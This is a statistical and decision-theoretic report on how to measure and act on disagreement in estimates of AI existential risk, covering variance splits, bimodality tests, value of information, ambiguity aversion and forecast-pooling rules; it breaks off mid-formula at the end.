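# Shared uncertainty and polarized disagreement in estimates of AI risk

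## What an average leaves out, and how to measure it

Estimates of AI risk are probabilities that researchers, forecasters and members of the public give for very bad outcomes of artificial intelligence, most often human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment of humanity. People who work on the subject often call such a probability "P(doom)". Individual estimates cover nearly the whole range from 0 to 100%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who considers it effectively zero. Surveys usually summarize such estimates with a mean or a median, which doesn't show how they are distributed across the range.

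Two groups of a hundred people can both give catastrophe a mean probability of 50% while holding very different views. In the first, everyone says 50%. In the second, fifty people say 5% and fifty say 95%. This report uses "shared uncertainty" for the first case, where each person is in doubt, and "polarized disagreement" for the second, where hardly anyone is in much doubt but the two halves contradict each other. A funder choosing what research to pay for, or a government seeking everyone's consent to a policy, may need to do quite different things in the two cases.

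### Four patterns with the same mean

Even a group in which everyone says 50% may be judging something like a fair coin, where the chance is known and further study would change nothing, or may have very little evidence to go on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) separates the weight of evidence, meaning how much of it there is, from its balance, meaning which way it points. Evidence can be balanced because there is little of it, or because substantial pieces of it favour opposite answers. In either case a person may well say 50%, as they would for the coin, but one new finding could change their estimate a lot.

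A thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, retold in the encyclopedia, illustrates the difference. An urn holds ninety marbles. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, which suggests that they think blue is less likely than red. Many of the same people would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue", which suggests the reverse. No single probability for blue fits both choices if people simply pick the bet with the better expected payoff. Some experiments find this pattern of choices less common than textbooks imply. One explanation for it is that red has a known chance of one third, the chance of blue could be anywhere from zero to two thirds, and people dislike betting on an unknown chance. Someone who had to give a single number for each colour might still say "a third" for both red and blue.

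Members of a group can also disagree in two ways. They may form two clusters with a gap between them, like the 5% and 95% camps, or have a wide or lopsided spread of views with no gap. In an October 2005 survey described in *Communicating Uncertainty*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, experts estimated the probability that the H5N1 bird flu virus would begin to pass efficiently between humans within three years. Most of the public health experts answered around 10% and a minority went higher, forming one main group with a tail. The technology experts at the same meeting gave higher figures. Carnegie Mellon's *U.S. Unlikely To Have Enough Vaccines To Stop Avian Flu Pandemic* (2006) reports a median of 15% for the 19 medical experts and 60% for the 17 non-medical ones. A single figure for all 36 would have fallen between the two and described neither group well. According to the *Issues*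 article, the most likely explanation is that the technologists saw how worried the doctors were and inferred a high probability, when even a low probability of something so deadly was reason enough for worry.

A group can even agree on the wording of an estimate while disagreeing about the probability it expresses. The same article describes a 1951 US intelligence estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 1:4 to 4:1. Odds are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so these answers correspond to probabilities from 20% to 80%.

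### Splitting the variance

Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, can measure how much of a group's doubt comes from disagreement. We score the event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. If we pick a member of the group at random and the event happens with that member's probability, p, then the overall chance of a 1 is the group's mean probability, m. Because 0 and 1 are their own squares, the variance of the outcome is m − m², or m(1 − m). For one member alone, it is likewise p(1 − p).

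Now average p(1 − p) over the group. The result is m minus the average of p². The variance of p from member to member is the average of p² minus m². When the two are added, the average of p² cancels and m − m² remains:

m(1 − m) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

*Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) derives the same equation from the law of total variance for machine-learning classifiers. When the equation is applied to a panel of people, the first term on the right is within-person uncertainty and the second is between-person disagreement.

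For the group in which everyone says 50%, the within-person term is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the disagreement term is zero. In the split group, the within-person term is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. Each member's estimate lies 0.45 from the mean, so the disagreement term is 0.45² = 0.2025. The total is again 0.25, but disagreement makes up 81% of it.

The totals had to match because the left-hand side depends only on m. For a yes/no event, every group with the same mean has the same total variance, and the distribution of opinions within the group affects only how that total divides.

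Sale and colleagues call the within-person part aleatoric (chance in the world) and the between-person part epistemic (ignorance of what the chance is). In their setting, the variance of p equals the expected drop in squared error from learning the true chance. That interpretation assumes that the true chance is one of the candidates, but everyone on a panel may be wrong. Research might also reduce the within-person part, because a member who says 50% out of ignorance adds exactly as much to it as one who says 50% about a coin toss. The equation therefore separates doubt within members from disagreement between them, but it doesn't show whether anyone could remove either.

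### How firmly a person holds a number

Telling the coin from the urn takes more information than one probability per person. Some answers of 50% may not be probabilities. Survey researchers have long noticed a surplus of 50s, and Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is "Fifty‐Fifty"?*, trace it to the phrase "fifty-fifty", which people use to mean that they do not know. *What can we learn from the fifties?* examines forecasts of stock returns from 1999 to 2001 and estimates that at least 65% of the 50s convey no information. A group that appears to share a considered 50% may therefore contain many people who have declined to estimate.

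The direct remedy is to ask about confidence separately. Kestin and Soares did this in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey of 89 people who came to hear Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that advanced AI threatens human extinction. Before the talk, the audience's mean estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%, assuming AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Mean confidence was 2.72 on a scale from 1 to 5. Confidence rose after the event, even among people whose probability estimates had not changed. Because the audience chose to attend, its mean does not represent public opinion, but it is a good example of a group with a mean near 50%. Its members disagreed widely, and only 57% put the risk at 40% or higher. The survey collected estimates in bands, which Kestin and Soares scored at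 their midpoints. With that scoring, the upper 57% must have averaged at least 66% to produce the overall mean.

Forecasts of quantities can show both how much people disagree and how unsure each person is, because a person can give a range as well as a best guess. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked experts what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030. Each expert gave a best guess, which the outcome had an even chance of exceeding, and the 25th and 75th percentiles of their own expectations. The median best guess was 18%. A quarter of the experts gave best guesses of 9% or below and a quarter gave 30% or above, which is a measure of disagreement. The median 25th percentile was 9% and the median 75th percentile was 28%, which roughly indicates how unsure a typical expert was. The two ranges are almost the same width, but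 the best guesses alone would have shown only the disagreement. Across all the panel's questions of this type, disagreement between experts and individual uncertainty each account for about half of the variance. On yes/no questions, the same experts gave a single probability with no range.

The variance of a quantity splits much as before. *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts* (2024) gives the formula for economic surveys. The variance of the forecasters' averaged distribution equals the average individual variance plus the variance of the individual means. The total is no longer determined by the group's mean, so two panels with the same average forecast can differ in overall uncertainty. The formula holds only if all forecasters use the same set of outcome bins. Averaging can also distort the distribution's shape. If two forecasters each see a long tail of high outcomes but disagree about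 the centre, the average of their distributions can have its long tail on the low side.

When forecasters haven't been asked how uncertain they are, analysts have often used the spread of their best guesses as a substitute. Zarnowitz and Lambros (1987), in *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction*, tested this substitution on a quarterly survey of American forecasters who gave both point forecasts and probabilities for inflation and output growth. The spread of the point forecasts tended to understate the uncertainty the forecasters reported. They also illustrate that, in principle, each forecaster's distribution can be narrow or wide, whether the point forecasts agree or not. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) models one way agreement can mislead. In the model, as everyone's information ages, all forecasts drift towards the same long-run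 average, so disagreement falls while each forecaster's uncertainty rises. Close agreement about the risk of an unprecedented technology could arise in a similar way.

### Medians, quartiles and the choice of scale

A few very high estimates can raise the mean but barely affect the median, which is the middle estimate when all are ranked in order. In a 2023 survey that Kestin and Soares cite, 1,321 AI researchers' estimates of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A gap that large suggests a long upper tail, but it doesn't show whether the tail thins out gradually or ends in a second cluster.

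The median also has a weakness, because one person can change it greatly when a group is divided. Suppose 51 people estimate the risk at 5% and 50 estimate it at 95%. The median is 5%, but if one person switches from 5% to 95%, the median becomes 95%. The mean rises by less than one percentage point.

The interquartile range runs from the 25th percentile of the answers to the 75th, covering the middle half of the group. It is easy to read, and a few outliers have little effect on it, but it can miss a tail of extreme answers or a gap between clusters. The table compares five invented groups, using the medians of the lower and upper halves as the quartiles.

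| Group | Mean | Median | Interquartile range | Disagreement's share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% to 50% | 0% |
| Half at 5%, half at 95% | 50% | 50% | 5% to 95% | 81% |
| Half at 25%, half at 75% | 50% | 50% | 25% to 75% | 25% |
| Ten people at 5%, 15%, 25% and so on to 95% | 50% | 50% | 25% to 75% | 33% |
| Nineteen people at 1%, one at 81% | 5% | 1% | 1% to 1% | 64% |

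The ten evenly spaced people have the same mean, median and quartiles as the group split between 25% and 75%, but a larger variance, even though no gap divides them. In the last group, a single dissenter produces most of the variance. So neither a large variance nor a large share of variance due to disagreement shows that opinions form two clusters.

All these figures use a linear scale, on which equal distances represent equal differences in percentage points. Estimates of 0.01% and 1% are less than one point apart on this scale, so they merge into one bar on a chart running from 0 to 100%. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios, they are as far apart as 1% and 100%, because each pair differs by a factor of 100. The variance split is also linear. If half of a group estimates 0.01% and the other half estimates 1%, disagreement makes up only about half of one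 percent of the total variance, even though one estimate is 100 times the other.

The right scale depends on the use. A hundredfold difference between two small probabilities matters to an insurer pricing a rare disaster, but not to someone asking whether catastrophe is more likely than not. A logarithmic scale cannot show an answer of 0%, and it puts 90% and 99% close together even though the chance of survival is ten times smaller at 99%. The logarithm of the odds treats probabilities near 0% and near 100% alike, and some pooling rules, the formulas that combine several forecasts into one, use that scale.

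### Testing for two peaks

A histogram can show whether a set of estimates seems to form two clusters, and statistical tests can then check whether the gap between them might be due to chance in sampling. *The Dip Test of Unimodality* (Hartigan and Hartigan, 1985) describes the best-known test. It uses a curve that shows, for every value from 0 to 100%, the share of people whose estimate is at or below that value. If the estimates have one peak, the curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it, whereas two clusters make it rise, nearly level off and rise again. The test finds the single-peaked curve closest to the data and measures the largest vertical distance between the two, called the dip. It then compares this dip with those found in samples from a flat distribution, which tends to produce the largest dips of any single-peaked distribution when samples are large.

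The test assumes one peak unless there is strong evidence against it, so a negative result does not show that opinion is united. *Analyzing the fine structure of distributions* simulated two bell-shaped clusters of 15,500 points each and found that the test reliably detected them only once their centres were about 2.4 standard deviations apart. This is partly because two equal bell curves form a single hump until their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. If estimates within each camp had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, for example, camps centred on 35% and 65% would show no second peak. Expert panels have hundreds of members at most, and often far fewer, so their camps would have to be even further apart for the test to detect them reliably.

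A simpler statistic, the bimodality coefficient, errs in the other direction, by indicating two peaks where there is only one. It is the square of the skewness (a measure of lopsidedness) plus one, divided by a measure of how heavy the tails are. Values above 5/9, the figure for a flat distribution, count as a sign of two peaks. In *Good things peak in pairs*, Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues (2013) constructed a lopsided set of a hundred values that clearly had one peak but passed this threshold, and scored higher than a similar set with two real peaks. Estimates of AI risk are lopsided in the same way, with a mean three times the median in the 2023 survey. Pfister and colleagues advise running both tests and, where they conflict, checking the skewness and looking at the histogram.

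Interpreting the histogram requires accounting for respondents' habits, because a cluster of "fifty-fifty" answers forms its own peak. The distance between peaks matters as well as their number. A group divided evenly between 40% and 60% has two distinct clusters, but disagreement accounts for only 4% of its variance, and neither camp is at all sure of its answer.

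## When the average is enough for a decision, and when it is not

A decision-maker who must act once, on existing evidence, can ignore how estimates are spread around the average. Suppose a new technology is either safe or unsafe. Going ahead has a payoff of +1 if it is safe and −3 if it is unsafe, while holding back has a payoff of 0 either way. These payoffs are utilities, which measure how good or bad each outcome is for the decision-maker and already account for any risk aversion. If p is the probability that the technology is unsafe, the expected utility of going ahead is (1 − p) − 3p, or 1 − 4p, so going ahead is better than holding back only when p is below 25%.

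Suppose each camp in the group split between 5% and 95% is equally likely to be right. Going ahead is worth 0.80 if the low camp is right and −2.80 if the high camp is right, which averages to −1. If everyone says 50%, going ahead is worth 1 − 4 × 0.5, which is also −1. The answers match because 1 − 4p is a straight line in p, so averaging the payoffs over the camps gives the same result as calculating the payoff at the average probability. The decision-maker should hold back in both cases.

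In *Uncertainty about Probability*, Howard (1988) imagines a "definitive" number that a person would adopt as their probability if they knew it. His general principle is that someone who is unsure of that number and must decide without learning more should use the mean of the values they consider possible, rather than the median, which others had suggested. The difference can be large. For the earlier group of 51 people at 5% and 50 at 95%, the median makes going ahead look worth 0.80, but at the mean it is worth −0.98.

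A decision-maker who uses only the mean can still be cautious, because the size of the possible loss also counts. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask how much a planner acting for all of humanity would pay to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They calculate expected welfare and find that even a low probability justifies large spending on safety. With realistic risk aversion, the planner may prefer not to develop the technology if some extinction risk would remain. This caution comes from the stakes and the planner's attitude to risk, and does not depend on whether the probability is well established or disputed.

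The argument assumes that the group's plain mean is the right probability to use. Someone who trusts one camp more should give that camp's estimates more weight, and someone who thinks both camps are wrong should use neither. The argument also assumes a single decision, with no new information expected. Otherwise, the right choice can differ between two groups with the same mean.

### What a study is worth

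Suppose the decision-maker can first commission a study that will show which camp is right. There is a 50% chance that it will support the 5% camp, in which case going ahead will be worth 0.80. Otherwise it will support the 95% camp, and the decision-maker will hold back and get 0. The choice is therefore worth 0.40 on average with the study and 0 without it. The difference, 0.40, is the value of information, which is the expected gain from answering a question before deciding.

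If the 50% is irreducible chance, like a coin toss, the study can't reduce the uncertainty and is worth 0. But suppose everyone says 50% because each person finds the same two theories equally likely, one implying a 5% risk and the other 95%. A study that settles which theory is true is again worth 0.40, even though everyone agrees. Polarized disagreement is therefore a sign that there may be something to learn, but it isn't necessary. Nor is it sufficient, because the two camps could be arguing about something that no feasible study would settle.

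The table applies the same payoffs to the groups from the previous section. Except in the first two rows, it assumes that one member's estimate is correct, that each member is equally likely to be right, and that the study identifies the correct estimate.

| Group | Best choice now is worth | Choosing after the study is worth | Value of the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at 50%, from pure chance | 0 | 0 | 0 |
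| Everyone at 50%, each torn between 5% and 95% | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Half at 5%, half at 95% | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Half at 25%, half at 75% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten people at 5%, 15%, 25% and so on to 95% | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Nineteen people at 1%, one at 81% | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.11 |

The study is worth nothing to this decision-maker when the group is split into two clear camps at 25% and 75%. Going ahead only breaks even at 25%, so neither result would be a reason to change course. The study's value depends on whether the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold for action, and on how much is at stake when they do. Someone with different payoffs would have a different threshold and might find the same study very useful. In the last row, disagreement makes up most of the group's variance, but the study is worth only 0.11 because it has a one in twenty chance of showing that going ahead would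 be a mistake.

Real studies are seldom conclusive, and their value falls quickly as they become less reliable. Suppose a study of whether the 5% or the 95% camp is right gives the correct answer 90% of the time. If the result favours the 5% camp, the risk falls to 14% and going ahead is worth 0.44, which makes the study worth 0.22. At 80% reliability, the risk falls only to 23% and the study is worth 0.04. At 75%, the study is worth nothing, because even a favourable result leaves the risk at 27.5%, above the threshold for going ahead.

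Free information can never make the expected result worse for someone who uses ordinary probabilities. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in 1967, and Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, explain the proof with two urns. One holds only black marbles and the other only white. A fair coin picks the urn, and a bet on drawing black wins 3 or loses 1. Without further information, the bet is worth 1 on average. A person who first learns which urn was picked will bet only if it is the black one, for an average of 1.5. Someone who learns first can choose the best action for each possible finding instead of a single action for all of them, so their expected result can't be lower. They may still hear bad news, because the theorem concerns only what they should expect before they look.

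Howard compares perfect knowledge of the definitive probability with perfect knowledge of whether the event will happen. The second must be worth at least as much. In the split group, knowing the outcome in advance is worth 0.50, since half the time the technology is safe and the decision-maker gets the full +1. Learning which camp is right is worth 0.40, which is most of the possible benefit. In the coin-toss group, knowing the outcome in advance would also be worth 0.50, but no research can provide any of that benefit.

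### Facing the same risk repeatedly

The distribution of estimates also matters when the same unknown risk is taken more than once. Suppose each round of an activity carries an independent 50% chance of catastrophe. The chance of surviving ten rounds is 0.5 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.1%. If the risk is instead either 5% in every round or 95% in every round, with equal probability, the chance of surviving all ten is about 30%. Nearly all of that comes from the possibility that the low estimate is right, which would give about a 60% chance of surviving ten rounds.

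The two cases differ because surviving a round is evidence about which camp in the split group is right. The group's average risk is 50% before the first round. A safe first round is nineteen times as likely if the low camp is right, so afterwards that camp has a 95% chance of being right, and the risk for the second round is only 9.5%. With a known coin, the risk stays at 50% however many rounds have been safe.

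Over two rounds, the gain in survival is exactly the disagreement term from the variance equation. Two independent 50% risks leave a 25% chance of survival. The split group's figure is 45.25%, and the difference of 20.25 percentage points, or 0.2025, is the variance of its estimates. Longer runs require more than the mean and variance. Howard notes that the probability of any number of occurrences in n trials depends on the first n moments of the distribution, which are the averages of p, p², p³ and so on up to pⁿ. A mean alone is therefore enough for only one trial.

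Whether a split makes the outlook better or worse depends on how the losses add up. Howard's example is a group of nuclear power plants, where the failure of one can significantly raise the probability that another will fail, because it suggests that the whole group is less safe than people thought. With ten plants, the expected number of failures is five whether each plant's risk is known to be 50% or all ten share a risk that is equally likely to be 5% or 95%. An owner who can absorb eight failures but not nine faces about a 1% chance of ruin in the first case and 46% in the second. But if a single failure would end a society, the split is better for that society, because it raises the chance of no failures from 0.1% to 30%.

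Polarized disagreement can even reverse the decision about whether to go ahead. In an example with the earlier payoffs, the activity can run for up to ten rounds, and a catastrophe brings a loss of 3 and ends the sequence. With a known 50% risk, starting is worth about −2. If the 5% and 95% camps are equally likely to be right, starting is worth about +1.7, because the long run of gains if the low camp is right outweighs a bad first round. The first round therefore serves as an experiment, but it has a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe. A study that identified the right camp beforehand would raise the value to 3.2. Without the study, starting would not be worthwhile if the loss from a catastrophe were more than about 5.5, and the loss from human extinction would presumably be far greater than a few rounds of benefit.

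When a danger accumulates over time, the average estimate of its rate is a good guide to the risk over a short period but not over a long one. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models the danger of losing control of AI as a hazard, the chance per month that catastrophe happens if it has not happened already. A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives an 11% probability of catastrophe. Suppose instead that the hazard is unknown, and equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.019. The average is still 0.01, and the one-year probability is still about 11%. Over ten years, however, a known hazard of 0.01 gives a 70% chance of catastrophe, while the uncertain one gives 51%.

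These calculations assume that the risk is the same each time. In Gan's model, the risk rises with the capability of AI systems, so surviving a year with a weaker system is limited evidence about a stronger one. This weakens the case for treating early rounds as a test.

### Waiting before an irreversible choice

Sometimes going ahead looks better than holding back, but waiting for evidence is better than either. Suppose the decision-maker gives the 5% camp an 80% chance of being right. The mean risk is then 23%, and going ahead now is worth 0.08. If next year's evidence will show which camp is right, waiting is worth 0.64, because there is an 80% chance that the decision-maker will go ahead with an expected payoff of 0.80. A year's delay would have to destroy seven-eighths of that value before it made sense to start now. But if 23% is a known chance and no evidence is coming, there is no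 reason to wait.

Economists call the ability to make such a choice later a real option. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how companies adopt AI, explains that a firm should generally require more than a positive expected return before it commits to an irreversible investment with an uncertain payoff. The model compares immediate deployment with waiting and with running a small pilot. A firm that waits can see how the technology develops but gains no experience using it. A pilot costs money but provides that experience while leaving the larger decision open. Greater uncertainty can therefore be a reason to spend more now, as long as the money goes toward learning.

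Waiting is useful when a decision cannot be reversed. A firm that could withdraw before any harm occurred would lose little by starting early. Growiec and Prettner expect that humans could not reverse an AI takeover, because AI capabilities would grow much faster than human ones. If they are right, only evidence that arrives before a takeover can help.

However, a delay is a real option only if it meets three requirements, which *Pilot Early, Commit Late* takes from earlier research: a credible right to act later, a limited downside in the meantime, and a real decision to make when the time comes. A developer whose rival will go ahead anyway may not have a credible right to act later. The downside can also be too large, because waiting has its own dangers. Gan distinguishes the hazard of having a powerful AI system in use, which accumulates every month, from the hazard of advancing to a stronger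 one. Pausing development stops only the hazard of advancing. In his model, extra time is valuable only if safety research turns it into protection, and nobody has measured how well it does so. People who agree on the risk can therefore disagree about waiting because they expect different amounts of protection from the research.

### Rules that penalize unknown probabilities

The exceptions so far all follow from ordinary expected utility theory, applied to choices with more than one stage. Some theorists allow the distribution of opinion to matter even in a single choice when no new information is expected. They take seriously the preference for known probabilities in Ellsberg's thought experiment. Economists call a situation with unknown probabilities ambiguous, and a dislike of such situations ambiguity aversion.

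In the best-known rule, described by Gilboa and Schmeidler in 1989, a decision-maker calculates the expected utility of each action under every probability in a set and judges the action by its lowest result. This worst-case rule is less extreme than assuming that the worst outcome will happen, since the decision-maker still weighs outcomes by their probability. If nineteen people say 1% and one says 81%, the value of going ahead is −2.24 under the rule, based on the 81% estimate, compared with +0.80 using the mean. The decision-maker therefore holds back, and would still do so if a thousand people said 1%. The number of people who hold a view and their credibility matter only in deciding whose estimates to include.

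Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the rule from conditions on a person's preferences. The most distinctive condition favours hedging, in that someone who is indifferent between two gambles should find a mixture of them at least as good as either. In Ellsberg's urn, the chances of winning a bet on blue or a bet on yellow are unknown, but tossing a fair coin to choose between them gives exactly a one-in-three chance of winning, whatever the mix of colours. An ambiguity-averse person may prefer the coin toss, while an expected-utility maximizer who is indifferent between the two bets gains nothing from it.

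Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, offer a more gradual rule. Their first example of where it applies is a manager who hears different probabilities of success from different experts and has some view of how credible each one is. The manager works out the expected utility of an action under each expert's probability, transforms each result with a function φ, and averages the transformed results using the experts' credibility as weights:

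V = average over experts of φ(expected utility according to that expert)

If φ is a straight line, the rule reduces to ordinary expected utility and only the mean matters. If φ is concave, meaning that it flattens as results improve, a pessimistic estimate from one expert lowers the score by more than an equally optimistic one raises it. Of two groups with the same mean, the more divided one therefore scores lower. Klibanoff and colleagues single out the form φ(x) = −e^(−αx)/α, where α measures how strong the aversion is. For the nineteen people at 1% and the one at 81%, the value of going ahead, converted back into utility, is 0.80 when α is close to zero, 0.18 when α is 1 and −0.76 when α is 2. As α grows without limit, the value approaches the worst-case figure of −2.24. If all twenty people knew the risk to be 5%, the value would be 0.80 at every α.

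Both rules can treat quite different groups alike. Suppose one expert says the risk is 5% and another says 95%. A worst-case decision-maker can get the same range from them as from two experts who agree that the risk lies somewhere between 5% and 95%. The first situation is conflict and the second is imprecision. Gajdos and Vergnaud, in *Decisions with conflicting and imprecise information*, cite experiments in which people, including professional actuaries, tended to dislike conflict more than imprecision.

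Others see no need for such rules. Baron (2017), in *Uncertainty and Probability within Utilitarian Theory*, argues that the difference between ambiguity and ordinary risk is a matter of perception. On his view, probabilities are personal degrees of belief, so a person always has one to use, and a theory of good decisions needs no separate category for unknown probabilities. People may still feel uneasy about a disputed number, but on this view they should not let that unease affect their decision once they have accounted for the benefits of learning more and waiting.

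### Paying to avoid information

The most damaging objection to ambiguity aversion is that it can lead people to refuse free information. Bradley and Steele give an example in which ten black and ten white marbles are divided in an unknown way between two urns of ten. A fair coin picks an urn, a marble is drawn from it, and a bet on black wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. The overall chance of black is exactly 50% however the marbles are divided, so the bet has an expected value of 1, and someone who judges bets by their worst-case expected value accepts it. If they first learn which urn the coin picked, the chance of black in that urn could be anything from 0 to 100%. The worst-case value then falls to −1, and they decline the bet whichever urn it is. Someone who foresees this would pay any amount below 1 to avoid learning which urn was picked.

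The example also applies to a committee. One member, Mrs. Black, is sure that the first urn holds all the black marbles, and another, Mr. White, is sure that the second does. Either member, deciding alone, would gain by learning which urn the coin had picked. But if the committee judges every bet by its most pessimistic member, both know that it will refuse to bet once the urn is known. They therefore agree to pay not to find out, even though both consider the information useful, because neither controls what the committee will do with it.

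Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that the problem is fundamental. In an example from their earlier draft, an urn holds 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow in unknown proportion. One ball is drawn, and a person may pay a fee for a prize of 10 if it is yellow. They then hear whether it is yellow and, if it isn't, bet on black or red for the same prize. An ambiguity-averse person who has paid the fee plans to bet on red, because red and yellow together have a known chance of two thirds. If they haven't paid, they plan to bet on black, which has a known chance of one third. But once yellow is ruled out, the only difference between the two situations is a fee they can't recover. If they keep to their plans, a sunk cost determines how they bet. If they reconsider after hearing the news, they may abandon a good plan and end up with less than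 they could have had, whatever colour is drawn. If they expect to reconsider, they may prefer not to hear the news.

Some defenders propose revising beliefs so that they always support the original plan, by discarding the probabilities that would upset it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that people would then draw different conclusions from the same evidence depending on what they had planned to do. Bradley and Steele instead recommend a more permissive rule, which excludes an action only if some alternative is better according to every probability in the set. They prove that this rule never requires anyone to pay to avoid free evidence. It still allows them to do so, and it often gives a divided committee no recommendation. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) keeps a version of worst-case choice but restricts the beliefs to which it applies. Under those restrictions, more informative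 experiments are always at least as valuable as less informative ones, so not every worst-case rule leads people to refuse evidence.

A committee can also avoid the problem by averaging its members' probabilities and acting on the result. Mrs. Black and Mr. White would then put the chance of black at 50% both before and after learning which urn the coin had picked. They would take the bet either way, for an expected payoff of 1, and would have no reason to pay to avoid learning which urn it was. But they would gain nothing from the information, even though each of them alone would expect to use it to raise the payoff to 1.5. To do better, they would need evidence about which of them is right.

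## How rules for combining forecasts treat disagreement

The calculations so far used the plain mean of a group's estimates as the group's probability. Other pooling rules can give a very different number from the same estimates. The rules differ in how much weight they give to extreme estimates, so choosing one means taking a view about why people disagree.

### Three kinds of average

The geometric mean of odds is a popular alternative to the median and the arithmetic mean, which is the plain mean used so far. To calculate it, we convert each probability to odds, multiply the odds of all n people together, take the nth root, and convert the result back to a probability. Averaging the logarithms of the odds (the log-odds) and converting back to a probability gives the same answer. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) treats the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds as versions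 of one procedure, which transforms each forecast, averages the results, and then reverses the transformation. The arithmetic mean leaves the probabilities unchanged before averaging, while the geometric mean of odds converts them to log-odds.

In a debate study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the sceptical group's figure was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%. If half of a group gave each figure, the arithmetic mean would be about 10%. The geometric mean of the odds (0.0012 and 0.25) would be 0.0173, which is a probability of 1.7%. The median is conventionally placed halfway between the two camps, at about 10%, but adding one person to either camp would move it to that camp's figure.

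For a group split evenly between 5% and 95%, the arithmetic mean is 50%, and so is the geometric mean of odds, because odds of 1/19 and 19 multiply to 1. The two means differ when the estimates are not symmetric around 50%, especially when some are close to zero. If the sceptical group lowered its estimate a hundredfold, from 0.12% to 0.0012%, the arithmetic mean would stay at 10%, but the geometric mean of odds would fall from 1.7% to 0.17%. If the concerned group instead doubled its estimate from 20% to 40%, the arithmetic mean would rise from 10% to 20%, and the geometric mean of odds would rise only from 1.7% to 2.8%.

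The choice of combining rule can change a decision. Suppose going ahead with a technology gains 1 if it is safe and loses 19 if it isn't, so it is worthwhile only when the risk is below 5%. With the same estimates, the expected value of going ahead is −1.01 using the arithmetic mean and +0.66 using the geometric mean of odds.

### Arguments for each rule

Forecasters are often scored by the squared distance between their probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which combines repeated forecasts by AI systems, points out that the arithmetic mean scores at least as well as the individual forecasts do on average. The improvement equals the variance of the forecasts. If one person says 5% and another says 95%, their scores average 0.4525 and their mean forecast of 50% scores 0.25, whatever the outcome. The difference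 of 0.2025 is the disagreement term from the variance equation.

The arithmetic mean also keeps probabilities consistent with each other. In an example from *Average probabilities, not log odds*, exactly one of three events must happen. Each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. The geometric mean of odds gives every event 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. Rescaling would bring each up to a third, but an event's probability would then rise merely because someone had also asked about the other two.

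In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) explain a theorem that applies when there are more than two possible outcomes. It shows that weighted arithmetic means are the only rules that satisfy two conditions: a unanimous group keeps its opinion, and the pooled probability of an event depends only on what members say about that event. The second condition prevents a chair from shifting the group's estimate by adding items to the agenda. But each member's weight must be the same for every event, so a panel can't give engineers more weight on software and diplomats more weight on treaties. Dietrich and List conclude that the arithmetic mean can be justified as a fair procedure, but that other rules make better use of evidence.

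One of those rules is the geometric mean of odds, whose main attraction is how it handles new evidence. Suppose everyone in the group at 0.12% and 20% agrees that a new finding is ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Each person's odds rise tenfold, and so does the geometric mean, giving a pooled probability of 14.8% whether members update before or after pooling. An equally weighted arithmetic mean of their probabilities gives 36% if they update first and 53% if they pool first. Someone who thinks one camp is right can remove this discrepancy by giving the concerned camp more weight after the finding, because that camp thought the finding more likely.

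Each mean is also vulnerable to a different kind of bad forecast. A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* imagines nine people who put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth who says one in ten. The arithmetic mean is about one in a hundred, which would make a ticket seem well worth buying, while the geometric mean of odds is about one in 20 million. But a careless estimate near zero can pull the geometric mean arbitrarily close to zero, and a single answer of exactly 0% makes it zero if nobody says 100%.

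### Matching the rule to the evidence

The right rule depends on how the experts' evidence is related. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) derives the formula that gives the correct probability in different situations and checks the results by simulation. If each estimate describes a different case and only one case applies, the correct formula is the arithmetic mean, weighted by the probability of each case. This rule suits a person who is unsure which of several models is right. For example, someone who gives equal weight to a theory that implies a 0.12% risk and another that implies 20% should estimate the risk at about 10%.

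If experts start from the same prior probability and then gather independent evidence, the pooled estimate should reflect all of their evidence. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts who start at 50% and separately find evidence that lowers their estimates to 25%. Each has found 3:1 evidence against the event, which combines to 9:1, so the pooled probability is 10%. If both had started at 10% and risen to 25%, the pooled probability would be 50%. Two estimates of 25% can therefore justify a pooled probability below or above 25%, depending on where the experts started.

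For two experts with prior probability π, Tammet and colleagues give the formula

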